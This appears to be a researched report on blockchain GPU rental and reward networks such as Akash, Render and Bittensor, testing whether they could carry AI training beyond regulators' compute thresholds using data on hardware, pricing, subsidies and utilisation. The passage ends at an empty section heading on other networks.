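# The Track Record of Blockchain Compute Marketplaces and What It Says About Ungovernable AI Training

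## Blockchain compute marketplaces and the oversight of AI training

A blockchain compute marketplace is a network in which independent owners rent computer processors to strangers, while a blockchain (a shared public ledger) records the offers, the agreements or the rewards. The owners, known as providers, range from people with a single gaming PC to companies with whole data centres. Golem, Render, Akash, io.net, Aethir and Bittensor are among the best-known networks. They interest people who work on AI regulation because many plans for overseeing the training of powerful models depend on such training needing a great many chips, which so far have sat in a small number of large, conspicuous buildings. If many anonymous owners could pool enough chips over the internet, those plans would lose their basis.

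### Chips, operations and the cost of training

The key processor here is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images. Drawing images requires many small calculations that can run in parallel. Training an AI model does too, on a vast scale, and Akash Network attributes the demand for GPUs to their ability to run such calculations in parallel. Analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU.

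A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, while FLOPS, or FLOP/s, means operations per second. *GPT@home*, an essay from Gensyn, a company that promotes training over the internet, puts a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 99 billion billion operations a second, or roughly 10^15 per chip. This is a peak rate, and Gensyn says the leading laboratories struggle to reach 40% of it even in purpose-built data centres.

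A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text in batches, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch. The text is split into words or pieces of words called tokens. This report calls them "text tokens" to distinguish them from crypto tokens. Inference means running the finished model to get answers.

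A simple rule gives the cost of pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × text tokens

The six has a plain origin. For each text token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which comes to two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so four more. (Some models use only a part of their parameters for any given text token, and for those only the active part counts.)

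The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion text tokens. That works out to 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same total. One H100 running at 40% of its peak would need nearly five years to do this much computation. Sixty would need about a month if none had to wait for the others.

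Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per text token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2e13 FLOP, a three-billionth of the compute used to train it. Inference also requires less coordination between machines. Customers' questions are independent, so separate machines can answer them without communicating. In training, all the machines update the same model and must keep synchronizing their changes. A marketplace that is good at one kind of work may therefore be poor at the other.

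### What a blockchain adds to a computing market

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers over the internet without a blockchain. Customers trust the company and pay by card, and courts can enforce the agreement. Strangers trading with each other start without these safeguards. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of and update under shared rules, so no single company can quietly rewrite it. It can also run small programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and release it when set conditions are met. A provider can therefore take a job from a customer in another country without either knowing the other's name, with the deposit held in the ledger until the work is over.

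The ledger is also public. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examines who earned what on Bittensor, using more than 6.6 million daily records of participants' holdings and rewards downloaded from the ledger. No cloud company offers outsiders comparable data.

The third addition, the network's own token, is unusual and does the most to explain how these networks grew. A token is a digital unit that people trade on exchanges, and a network can give new ones to providers before it has any customers. These payments are called emissions. A new marketplace needs sellers to attract buyers and buyers to attract sellers, and emissions bring in the sellers by paying them to be available even when nobody is buying. Existing token holders bear the cost, since each new token dilutes their share. A long list of machines on such a network therefore shows that the rewards were attractive, but not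 that there was demand for computing. Many networks also ask participants to lock up tokens as a deposit, or stake, which gives them a vote on some networks and can be forfeited for cheating on others.

### A short history, from 2016

People were pooling strangers' computers long before anyone paid for it in tokens. SETI@home, which began in 1999, used the computers of more than five million volunteers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.4 billion billion operations a second during the COVID pandemic. Gensyn presents both as forerunners and argues that paid networks will grow much larger than volunteer ones did.

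Golem was the first of the paid networks described here to sell a token. Its team, in Poland, opened a crowdfunding sale on 11 November 2016, planned to last up to three weeks and capped at 820,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. By Golem's own account, buyers reached the cap in 29 minutes. SiliconANGLE's *Meet Golem, the crowdsourced supercomputer that just raised $8.6 million* (2016) called the sale the second-largest crowdfunding in the history of cryptocurrency, and listed scientific discovery and artificial intelligence among the project's aims. Buyers could not yet use the tokens to pay for computing. Bitcoin Magazine's *Golem, the "Airbnb for Computers," Launches on Ethereum Mainnet in Beta* (2018) dates the first test version that let users earn and spend real tokens for computations to 10 April 2018. Golem's terms ruled out creating any tokens after the sale, so it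 could not pay providers with newly created tokens as later networks did.

Render followed a similar course. Jules Urbach, founder of the graphics company OTOY, conceived it in 2009 as a way for artists to borrow idle GPUs to render demanding 3D images. According to the Render Network Foundation's *Press Resources*, the first public token sale was in October 2017 and the network opened to the public on 27 April 2020. The foundation now also seeks to attract developers who want to train and tune AI models.

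Akash set out to be a general-purpose cloud. Its first blockchain, launched in September 2020, handled only staking and voting. The market opened the following March as an auction in which providers bid for customers' jobs. In *Akash Network Launches Akash MAINNET 2, the First Decentralized Open-Source Cloud*, Ly quotes the company's chief technology officer, Adam Bozanich, calling it "permissionless" and "censorship-resistant". Permissionless means open to anyone who meets the technical requirements, with no approved list. Akash added GPUs two and a half years after the market opened, when the boom in language models had made them scarce. Ubergizmo's *Startup pays for your extra GPU power to train AI* (2023) described a market that offered both H100s and consumer cards. The upgrade that added GPUs also let customers pay in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, because prices in Akash's own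 token could change sharply during a long rental.

The newest two of these networks made AI their selling point from the start. io.net, which gathers GPUs from many suppliers, launched its token on the big exchanges in June 2024, and the price promptly fell by a fifth (crypto.news, *io.net (IO) price slumps 20% on Binance launch*). Aethir's token appeared in the same week. In March of that year, Aethir had raised ether worth $100 million, nearly twelve times what Golem had raised, by selling more than 91,000 licences for "checker nodes". According to Aethir (2025), a checker node monitors other people's GPUs and earns tokens for staying online and performing well. Buyers of these licences therefore paid for the right to earn future rewards, and their purchases supplied no GPUs.

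All five of these are rental networks, in which customers pay to use a machine or have a job run on one. Bittensor is a different kind, a reward network. Its first version ran from January to May 2021, and its developers restarted it that November. According to Taostats, the present network dates from 20 March 2023. It consists of "subnets", each a continuing contest in a task such as answering prompts or predicting protein shapes. Providers, whom Bittensor calls miners, do the task, and validators score the results. The network pays newly created tokens to the miners, the validators and the subnet's owner, whether or not an outside customer wants the output. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports 128 active subnets in March 2026. Bittensor is modelled on Bitcoin and has the same limit of 21 million tokens. Lui and Sun quote its founding paper, which describes miners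 "who can exist globally and anonymously".

### Why overseers count chips

Compute-based oversight uses rules and monitoring to find AI training through the chips, clusters and total computation it needs. Regulators have few other ways to learn about a powerful model before its release. Data and code can be copied without a trace, but chips are physical objects that must be made, shipped, housed, cooled and powered. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts, about as much power as 80,000 households use, and describes large clusters as easy to detect and owned by only a few parties.

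The totals also serve as a rough proxy for what a model can do. A recital to the EU's AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability. But a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to examine yet, and two important laws now use it to set a threshold.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the AI Act's class of models with systemic risk. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class if it judges the model equally capable, and it can change the threshold. The rules on AI models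 became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places the duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained such a model or begun to. That person must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions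 every year and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

Those outsiders have had something to observe because large training runs need thousands of chips. By a rough calculation, a 100-day run on H100s at 40% of peak needs about 3,000 chips to reach 1e25 FLOP and about 29,000 to reach 1e26. The 10-billion-parameter model above used about 1/170 of the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

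### The claim in five links

Gensyn's essay makes the builders' case that crypto networks can gather computing power "several orders of magnitude greater than the largest cloud training clusters" now in prospect. Gensyn wants this to support open research and wider ownership, and does not argue for evading regulators. On the governance side, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier, the scale of the largest models of the day. Kryś and colleagues worry about a network with "no off-switch". They distinguish distributed training, where one coordinator runs a job across several distant sites, from decentralised training, where many independent owners contribute the hardware. A company that links its own data centres is doing distributed training, and regulators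 can still find it. Compute marketplaces might make decentralised training possible.

Together, the two halves lead to the strong claim that blockchain compute marketplaces could carry frontier training beyond the reach of regulators. This claim consists of five linked claims, and later sections test each one against what the networks have delivered.

1. **Enough hardware can be drawn in.** Owners of suitable GPUs must prefer a token network to their other options, and must stay when the token's price falls. Old gaming cards count for little if the job needs data-centre chips.

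2. **The network can catch fake machines and fake work.** Where a network pays strangers for having a GPU, some will invent one, and where it pays for results, some will send rubbish. Even SETI@home, Gensyn concedes, had cheats, and it paid nothing. In training, bad work from one participant can also spoil the model that everyone else is building.

3. **One model can be trained across slow connections.** Inside a data centre, special cabling lets thousands of GPUs exchange updates almost continuously. Owners scattered over the internet have far less capacity between them, so the method of training has to change, at a tolerable cost in quality.

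4. **The total can reach frontier scale.** Proving that a method works with a few dozen machines is one thing. The network must bring real, suitable hardware to bear on a single model in quantities that rival the largest companies', and the frontier does not stand still in the meantime.

5. **No one can be made to stop it.** If a company writes the software, a foundation holds the funds or a handful of large stakeholders can outvote the rest, then a regulator has someone to call on. The same goes for the data centres in which the machines stand.

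The strong claim is true only if all five links hold at once in the same network. Hardware on one network, good checks on another and a clever training method on a third are not enough to produce a frontier model. Weaker versions of the claim can be true even if a link fails. The legal thresholds are separate from the frontier, so a network that never came near the largest models might still pass 1e25 FLOP with nobody in particular responsible for it. In that case, the fifth link would matter more to an EU regulator than the first and fourth.

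## How rental networks match jobs with machines and pay for them

A rental network has to find each customer a suitable machine and make sure the machine's owner gets paid, even though customer and owner have never met. This process is easiest to observe on Akash, because its trades take place on a public ledger and its documentation describes each step.

### One week on Akash

Suppose a developer wants to rent one H200 for a week. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The developer hopes to pay about $2 an hour and will pay at most $3 (both prices are illustrative).

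The developer first writes a deployment file. It names the container to run (a program packaged with the other software it needs) and lists the processors, memory and storage. It can also specify a GPU model, a location, or a provider that an auditor has vouched for. Finally, it sets a maximum price, which Akash counts per block. A block is the batch of transactions that the blockchain adds to its ledger roughly every six seconds, so there are about 600 an hour. Prices are in uact, or millionths of an ACT, a credit worth one dollar. A maximum of $3 an hour is therefore about 5,000 uact a block.

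Once the developer submits the file and a deposit, the blockchain records the request and opens an order for about five minutes. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, bids usually arrive within two minutes. Each bidder also puts down a deposit, which it gets back when the bid closes, and reserves the hardware until then. Suppose three providers bid 4,000, 3,750 and 3,333 uact a block, or $2.40, $2.25 and $2.00 an hour. The developer may pick any of them, perhaps paying more for a provider with a better record. If the developer picks the $2.00 bid, the blockchain creates a lease at that price and the other two providers release their machines.

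Providers don't have to bid on a job, however. Akash Network advertises H200s for rent, but *Akash Network*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a failed attempt to rent just one. The reviewers couldn't get an H100 either, and then waited a few hours for a 4090, a consumer card, without receiving a bid. They judged the network "basically not ready for any workloads".

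Once the lease is in place, the developer's software sends a second document, the manifest, directly to the provider without putting it on the blockchain. The manifest contains the full configuration. The provider downloads the container and starts it, typically within a minute. All the computing happens on the provider's machine, while the computers that maintain the blockchain only keep the accounts. The developer has to trust the machine's operator not to look at the data, unless the machine has special hardware for confidential computing.

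The developer pays 3,333 uact per block, and a week has 100,800 blocks, so the bill comes to $336. The money sits in escrow, an account on the blockchain that neither party can empty at will. The minimum deposit of about $5 would keep the H200 running for two and a half hours, so the developer must either deposit the whole week's cost or keep topping up. The provider's earnings grow with every block, and it can withdraw them whenever it likes. Akash Network rules out sending a transfer with every block, or every six seconds, for performance and security reasons.

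If the developer deposits $336 and closes the lease after three days, the provider keeps $144 and the developer gets the other $192 back. If the escrow runs out, the lease ends and the program stops. The provider can also end the lease early. This is rare, according to Akash's documentation, but it means the lease fixes the price without guaranteeing the machine for the full week the developer planned. A website can move to another machine with little disruption. A training run loses any progress made since it last saved a copy of the model, and other machines that depend on the one that left may have to wait too.

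The format of the deployment file suggests that its designers had websites and chatbots in mind. One service can request at most 24 GPUs. It can run in up to 50 copies, but the provider treats the copies as interchangeable and spreads incoming traffic among them, as is usual for websites and chatbots. A file can also describe several groups of services, and different providers can win different groups, but the lease does not make their machines behave as one cluster. Anyone who wanted to train a model across them would have to supply the software and use whatever internet connections the providers had.

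### Paying for tasks and finished frames

Akash customers pay for rental time, whether or not they use it well. Golem and Render developed around jobs that can be split into parts.

On Golem, the customer, or requestor, typically has a large batch of independent calculations, such as the same simulation with thousands of different settings. The requestor packages the program into an image that any provider can run and publishes a description of the machines it needs. Providers publish offers listing their hardware and their prices in Golem's token. The requestor's software compares the offers, makes agreements with as many providers as the job needs, sends each one a piece of the work and collects the results. If a provider fails, the software gives its piece to another provider. The parties' computers exchange all of this directly and use the blockchain only for payment. Golem therefore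 has a public record of payments but no public order book like Akash's.

Render handles an even narrower range of jobs. An artist uploads a 3D scene, and the network divides its frames among GPU owners, called node operators. They can work on different frames at the same time because no frame depends on another being finished. Render measures work with a benchmark of how fast a GPU draws standard scenes, so an hour on a fast GPU costs more than an hour on a slow one. It also sorts operators into tiers. The upper tiers cost more and offer more trusted or faster service, while the economy tier is cheap but the artist may have to wait. The artist first sees watermarked versions of the frames and approves them before the operator is paid.

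That last step works because an artist can spot a bad frame, but nobody can tell by looking that a proposed change to ten billion parameters is wrong. Golem and Render have shown that strangers' machines can share a large job when its pieces are independent, which falls short of showing that they can share a training run.

io.net and Aethir begin with capacity that already exists. A data centre or a former cryptocurrency mine has GPUs with no customers, installs the network's software, and lets the network sell time on them. io.net lists such machines alongside those of smaller owners and lets customers rent them in groups. Aethir concentrates on companies with racks of data-centre chips. For the owner, the network is one more sales channel, to be dropped if a better one comes along. This is a quicker way to gather serious hardware than signing up gamers one at a time, but it brings in little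 that was hidden before. The chips stand in commercial buildings whose owners have names, addresses and electricity contracts.

### Prices in dollars, payment in tokens

Akash at first accepted payment only in its own token, AKT, which exposed both sides of a long lease to swings in the token's price. AKT rose from about $0.28 on 5 February 2026 to about $0.60 on 21 March, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by the research firm Messari. A machine rented for $2 an hour on the first date, with the price fixed in AKT, would have cost nearly $4.30 an hour on the second. When the token falls, the provider loses instead, because it must pay for electricity in ordinary money. Javed (2026) argues in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* that businesses will not start a month-long training job on such terms.

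Dollar payment solves that problem but weakens demand for the network's own token. When Akash began to accept USDC, a dollar-pegged token, customers no longer needed AKT to rent machines. The network tried to make up for this with a levy on each lease. Horn's *The Supercloud for AI Is Live* gives the rate as 4% for payments in AKT and 20% for payments in USDC. On the developer's $336, the higher rate comes to $67. Part of the proceeds went to people who had staked AKT. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the proposal for the present system, credits USDC with a significant rise in revenue but concedes that the staking rewards were too small to sustain AKT's value. That value matters because the network's security depends on staked tokens.

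The replacement, burn-and-mint, went live on 23 March 2026. It removes the levy and puts AKT back into every payment, while both sides still deal in dollars. If the developer needs $336 of credit and AKT costs $0.50, its price at the end of that month, the developer hands over 672 AKT. The network takes them out of circulation and gives the developer 336 ACT, a token that pays for computing and cannot be traded. As the lease runs, the ACT passes to the provider, who can exchange it for $336 worth of AKT at the price at that time. The original proposal had the network pay providers in AKT directly, but Akash Network's *Mainnet 17*, the guide to the upgrade, has them paid in ACT.

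Leaving aside a conversion charge of at most 0.25%, the effect on the supply of tokens is:

change in AKT supply = dollars spent × (1 / price at redemption − 1 / price at purchase)

For the week on the H200, this gives:

| AKT price when the provider redeems | AKT the provider receives | Change in supply |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 840 | +168 |
| $0.50 | 672 | none |
| $0.60 | 560 | −112 |

Spending on Akash does not by itself permanently reduce the supply of AKT, although Javed writes that every dollar spent does. In the table, the network issues exactly as many tokens as it burned if the price stays the same, and more if the price falls, at the expense of everyone who holds AKT. Spending does create buyers for AKT, but a provider with bills to pay will probably sell the AKT it receives, and then the buying and selling roughly cancel out.

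The pool of AKT locked behind credit that customers have bought but not yet used does last, but so far it must be small. TokenPost reports lease revenue of about $253,000 for the first quarter of 2026, or about $19,000 a week, when all the AKT in circulation was worth about $131 million. Even if every customer kept a full week's credit in hand, less than 0.02 percent of that AKT would be locked.

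The scheme also has a weak spot, which its designers knew about. "Burned" AKT goes into a vault, and the network pays providers from there before it creates anything new. If the token falls, the vault no longer covers the credit outstanding. The network tracks this with a ratio:

collateral ratio = (AKT in the vault × AKT price) / ACT outstanding

If the ratio falls below 0.95, the network issues a warning. Below 0.90 it stops creating ACT, although running leases continue and their customers can top up in AKT. In the example the vault holds 672 AKT against 336 ACT, so the ratio starts at 1 and reaches 0.90 when AKT drops from $0.50 to $0.45. Falls of that size are not unusual. Daodu (2026) reports in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* that AKT lost 12.1% in the week to 3 November. Gains from earlier price rises help protect the vault, and the proposal called for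 a starting reserve. Without such protection, one week like that could leave new customers unable to buy credit. Akash tested the system for two weeks before the launch and found one bug, which made it skip the warning and immediately stop creating ACT. Its developers fixed the bug.

The network also cannot determine the price of AKT by itself, so it relies on outside price feeds each time it converts a payment, even though the market is promoted as having no middlemen. It averages the prices over half an hour to make manipulation harder and, under the original proposal, rejects them if they differ by more than about 1.5%.

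Render adopted burn-and-mint before Akash did. On both networks, customers pay a price set in ordinary money, and the network burns tokens of that value. Akash issues new tokens to match the customer's payment, but Render pays its operators from a scheduled issue of new tokens, so the amount it creates does not depend on the amount it burns. When demand is low, Render creates more tokens than it burns, and token holders subsidise the operators. The supply shrinks only if customers spend enough for burning to exceed the scheduled issue. According to Daodu, Render's token has lost 89% of its value since the network moved to the Solana blockchain, so burning has not been enough to hold up the price.

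### What the ledger records

Anyone can look up the H200 lease afterwards on the Akash ledger, which shows the two parties' addresses, the hardware the customer asked for, the price per block, and the blocks in which the lease began and ended. An outsider can also work out the most computation the lease could have provided. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so a week at its peak rate comes to about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take more than 16,000 such leases.

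A blockchain address does not name its owner. A customer can create any number of addresses and split a large job among them, and one address's total leases then reveal little about the job's size. The payer may also not be the user, because Akash Network lets a third party, such as a grant programme, fund a deployment without controlling it.

The purpose of the job is even harder to recover. Akash's documentation lists the choice of containers among the data the ledger stores, but a stock Nvidia container can be used either to run a chatbot or to train a model. When a customer updates a deployment, the ledger also records a hash of the new file. Someone who already has the file can check it against the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. The data, the model and the results never reach the ledger. An overseer who wanted to know what the H200 did that week would have to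 ask the customer or the provider.

These records may soon move to Solana, another blockchain. In early November 2026, holders of AKT approved shifting the token there, with 97.3% in favour. The marketplace itself stays on Akash's own blockchain until a separate vote, for which Daodu found no date. Akash expects that keeping the ledger for the entire marketplace on Solana would cost 0.075 of Solana's tokens a day, about $7 at early-November prices.

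Most of the money spent through Console, Akash's main website, now passes through Overclock Labs, the company that leads Akash's development. Console once required customers to bring a crypto wallet, but Overclock added card payments in late 2024, partly with $313,000 it had requested from the network's community fund. By April 2026 card users accounted for over 85% of spending on Console, according to Akash Network's *Console Split*. These customers sign up with an email address and never handle a token. Console converts their dollars into ACT, keeps about two days' cost in escrow for each deployment ($96 for the H200), and tops it up from their balance. The ledger shows only a wallet that Console manages for them, but a court can order the company to hand over their email address and card number. Akash Network's *Console Onboarding Guide* also recommends Overclock's own machines to new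 customers, so Overclock can both manage the wallet that pays for a lease and supply the machine.

Customers can still take the older route of renting with their own wallets. On 18 May 2026 Akash moved these customers to Console Air, a separate program that anyone can download and run. According to *Introducing Console Air* (Beauchamp, 2026), both versions use the same blockchain and providers. A developer who lost a Console account could therefore return with a wallet and bid for the same H200.

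## How much hardware rental networks have, how much is used, and for what

Akash, the best documented of the rental networks, is small. From January to March 2026 it had an average of 334 GPUs on offer, of which customers were using 84, according to Messari's report on the quarter, as summarised by TokenPost. That is fewer than six GPUs for each of the 58 active providers, while a standard AI server holds eight.

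The network had been more than twice as large three months earlier. The older figures marked "about" below are calculated from the percentage changes that Messari reports.

| Akash | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active providers (average) | 63 | 58 |
| GPUs on offer (average) | about 786 | 334 |
| GPUs in use (average) | about 197 | 84 |
| Active leases (average) | 610 | 583 |
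| New leases | about 34,300 | 43,540 |
| Lease revenue | $460,510 | $253,250 |
| Revenue per new lease | about $13.40 | about $5.80 |

New leases rose for the third quarter in a row while revenue fell by 45%, so the typical new customer was renting something small or cheap. Free trials may have added to the lease count. Javed's *2025 Year in Review* says Akash raised its trial credit from $10 to $100 in September 2025 and began closing trial deployments after 24 hours, so a trial user who wants to continue has to start a new lease each day.

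### Why the utilisation figures disagree

Utilisation here means the share of listed hardware under lease. Dividing 84 by 334 gives 25%, but Messari's report puts GPU utilisation at 33.7%.

The published GPU utilization figure probably comes from dividing the 84 GPUs in use by the 250 idle ones instead of by the total. That gives 33.6%, which matches the published figure to within rounding. The CPU figure seems to have the same error. Customers used 2,420 of Akash's 11,690 virtual CPUs, or 20.7%, but the published figure is 26.1%, which is the result of dividing by the idle CPUs. The published figures for storage (3.6%) and memory (8.1%) do use the total. This explanation remains uncertain because neither method reproduces the previous quarter's CPU figure of 17.7%. Even so, 25%, the share of all GPUs in use, fits the usual meaning of utilization.

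Akash itself gives a much higher figure. Javed reports average GPU utilisation of 60% for 2025 and calls it "industry-leading". That figure probably covers only the GPUs the network was subsidising. Akash Network's *PIP3.5*, a funding proposal from early 2026, lists similar utilisation for the subsidised GPUs from December 2024 to November 2025: 59% for H100s, 57% for H200s, 62% for A100s (the generation before the H100) and 56% for 4090s.

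Both figures can be right for early 2026, because the subsidised GPUs were much busier than the rest. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) gives the average utilisation of the 120 subsidised GPUs in February as 58.87%. If all of them were online that month, about 71 were in use, leaving only 13 of the network's 84 busy GPUs among the other 214. Utilisation among those 214 would then have been about 6%. This estimate is rough because it compares one month with a quarterly average.

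It doesn't explain the figures for the end of 2025. The second round of subsidies had paid for 808 GPUs, and 59% of those would be 477, yet Messari's figures imply that only about 197 GPUs were in use on the whole network in the last quarter. Either demand fell sharply during the year, many of the contracts had already ended, or the two sources count usage differently.

Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, has given other utilisation figures. According to the notice for his 2025 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, he would demonstrate how Akash had reached about 70% across mixed hardware. In Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, he puts the most powerful GPUs at nearly 100% and all GPUs together at about 50%. A utilisation figure for one of these networks means little without knowing its date and which machines it covers.

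### Who pays for the GPUs

Akash paid to bring many of its best GPUs onto the network. Under the network's provider incentive programme, Overclock Labs contracts with data centres for GPUs at a fixed hourly price, usually for a year. The money comes from the community pool, a fund of AKT that token holders control by voting. Customers lease the machines on the marketplace, and the lease revenue, less expenses, goes back to the pool. The pool therefore bears the loss if a machine stands idle.

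| Programme | GPUs contracted | Committed cost |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot (approved February 2024) | 328 | $5.1 million |
| Second pilot (November 2024) | 808 | $10.3 million |
| Third pilot (September 2025), after cuts | 32 | $0.35 million |
| PIP3.5 (early 2026) | 120 | $1.67 million |

Akash Network (2024) gives the costs of the first pilot, and Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* (2025) gives those of the second. Together the two pilots committed $15.4 million, about three times customers' total spending on Akash from its launch to March 2026. By September 2025 Overclock had returned to the pool nearly 500,000 AKT earned by the subsidised GPUs, then worth roughly half a million dollars. The pool also received refunds of unspent money, which Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* puts at 3.37 million AKT for the year.

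Akash Network's *Proposal to increase Community Pool Tax* (2025) reports that fees had grown by 565% in a year and attributes the growth "in large part" to the first two pilots of these payments.

At the start of 2026 several of the contracts were about to expire, and Overclock warned that the GPUs would leave the network unless it renewed the contracts. The average number of GPUs on offer fell by more than half that quarter. This is poor evidence for the first link in the strong claim, that owners of suitable hardware will join and stay. Owners of data-centre GPUs joined when somebody guaranteed their income, and many seem to have left when the guarantee ended.

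The renewal, proposal 315, budgets for 24 H100s at $1.50 an hour, 64 H200s at $2.00 and 32 A100s at $0.82, all for 12 months. Over the year's 8,760 hours, the H200s cost $1.12 million and all 120 GPUs cost $1.67 million. Lease revenue for the entire network, including websites and unsubsidised machines, was $1.01 million a year at the first quarter's rate, so the network was committing 1.65 times as much to these 120 GPUs as customers were paying for everything on it.

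Token holders evidently approved the plan, since the revenue-share proposal a few months later describes it as authorised and reports its results. The results were better than the first quarter suggested. Between February and May, utilisation of the subsidised GPUs rose from 59% to 72%, and the network's average daily revenue rose from $2,297 to $4,950. At May's rate, the network would earn $1.81 million a year, slightly more than the contracts cost. After daily revenue reached $7,130 on 28 May, Overclock expected $7,500 a day in June.

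Revenue rose by a factor of 2.2 and utilisation by only 1.2, so higher prices probably contributed more to the growth in revenue than higher use did. The 120 subsidised GPUs earned at most $1.35 per hour of use in February and $2.38 in May, assuming that all the revenue came from them. Their contracts cost an average of $1.59 per hour whether or not the GPUs were used, so in February they lost money even while customers were using them. Overclock credits its own sales work "in a supply-constrained market", but a general shortage of GPUs would raise prices on any network.

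The price at which such a contract breaks even is:

break-even price = contract price ÷ utilisation

An H200 that costs the pool $2.00 an hour must therefore rent for $3.40 at February's utilisation, or $2.77 at May's, to break even. The developer in the earlier example who rented one for $2.00 would have paid less than the break-even price, with AKT holders covering the difference. Under the new proposal, Overclock also keeps 10% of the pool's revenue from ordinary rentals and 30% from reserved ones.

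Paying for hardware in a network's own token also exposes the network to falls in the token's price. The third pilot was to bring in 32 of Nvidia's newer B200s and 48 smaller cards for $2.01 million, including a buffer against price swings. The pool released 1.86 million AKT, but by the time Overclock had sold the tokens, they brought in only $902,000. Overclock dropped the B200s, citing their price and scarcity, and moved the money to the older chips in proposal 315. A network that depends on its token to attract hardware can buy the least when the token's price is low, which is also when providers who earn in tokens have the most reason to leave.

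In August 2025 token holders approved Akash Network's *Akash Tenant Incentives Pilot* (2025), which paid to attract customers, just as the other programme paid to attract providers. Some of the spending on Akash since then may therefore be the network's own money.

### Records and totals

Akash customers have spent $5 million on compute since the network began. Javed's *Q1 2026 Report* says that Akash "crossed an all-time high of $5 million in compute spend" during the quarter, and Daodu repeated in November that spending had reached a record in the first quarter, but a running total can only go up. The annual figures confirm that the $5 million is cumulative, since $1.38 million in 2024, $3.15 million in 2025 and $0.25 million in early 2026 add up to $4.8 million. Revenue in the first quarter was about two-thirds below the 2025 quarterly average. It recovered in May, but daily revenue was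 still far below its peak of $13,000 in February 2025.

Customers created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, nearly six times as many as in 2024, but new leases rose by just 2%, to 126,025. A deployment is only a request until a provider wins the lease, so at most one request in 25 led to a running program. Javed interprets the increase in deployments as a shift to short, frequent inference jobs run by AI agents, but leases rose too little for the extra requests to have been jobs of any length. Javed also mentions a spam attack on the network in March 2025, which may account for part of the increase.

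Spending more than doubled in 2025, and the average lease rose from $11 to $25. By the first quarter of 2026, the average had fallen below $6.

### What customers run

AI inference is the main use of Akash's GPUs. Javed names several customers. Venice.ai, a chatbot company that markets itself on privacy, runs its "uncensored" models on Akash. Envision Labs rents "more than a dozen" A100s and H100s, varying the number with demand, to generate images and other media for clients. EaveAI transcribes audio conversations from the social network X. Customers also use Akash for game servers, blockchain nodes and ordinary websites, most of which need no GPU.

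One of the larger users of Akash is the network's own service, AkashML, which Akash's developers launched in November 2025. It runs open models such as Llama 3.3 70B and sells their output, so customers don't have to rent machines themselves. By the end of March it was handling 1.7 billion text tokens a day through OpenRouter, a website that passes developers' requests to competing suppliers. This is real demand from outside customers, but in the marketplace's figures one in-house service can look like many independent renters.

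Nobody has published how many GPUs AkashML uses, but its traffic on OpenRouter implies a range. If every request went to a model with 70 billion parameters, processing 1.7 billion text tokens would take 2 × 7×10^10 × 1.7×10^9, or about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Three H100s running at their peak could do that in a day. Inference usually runs well below the peak because chips spend much of their time fetching the model from memory, and at a tenth of the peak the service would need about 28 H100s. This traffic could therefore account for between a few and a third of the 84 busy GPUs. Many of the models AkashML offers use only part of their parameters for each text token, which would lower the number. Overclock names AkashML among the services that the subsidised GPUs made possible, so the network has partly been paying for hardware to run its own product.

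Some training happens on these networks too. In March 2026, two students at a 24-hour contest at Yale built camera glasses that recognise hand gestures, and used GPUs on Akash to train several versions of their small model at the same time. Each version trains on its own, so the machines don't need to exchange anything. According to Akash Network, the first subsidies attracted customers including Prime Intellect and Nous Research, both of which have trained models over the internet. But being a customer doesn't show that either company trained models on Akash, and Prime Intellect also resells computing power.

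Demand for consumer cards has been weaker than the vision of renting out idle gaming PCs would suggest. The third pilot was meant to contract 24 of Nvidia's RTX 5090s but stopped at eight for lack of demand. Weeks later, Akash opened early access to Homenode, a programme designed for inference that lets people rent out 4090s, 5090s and similar cards from home. Until then, Akash's providers had mostly been data-centre operators.

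### Other networks, and one ordinary cloud

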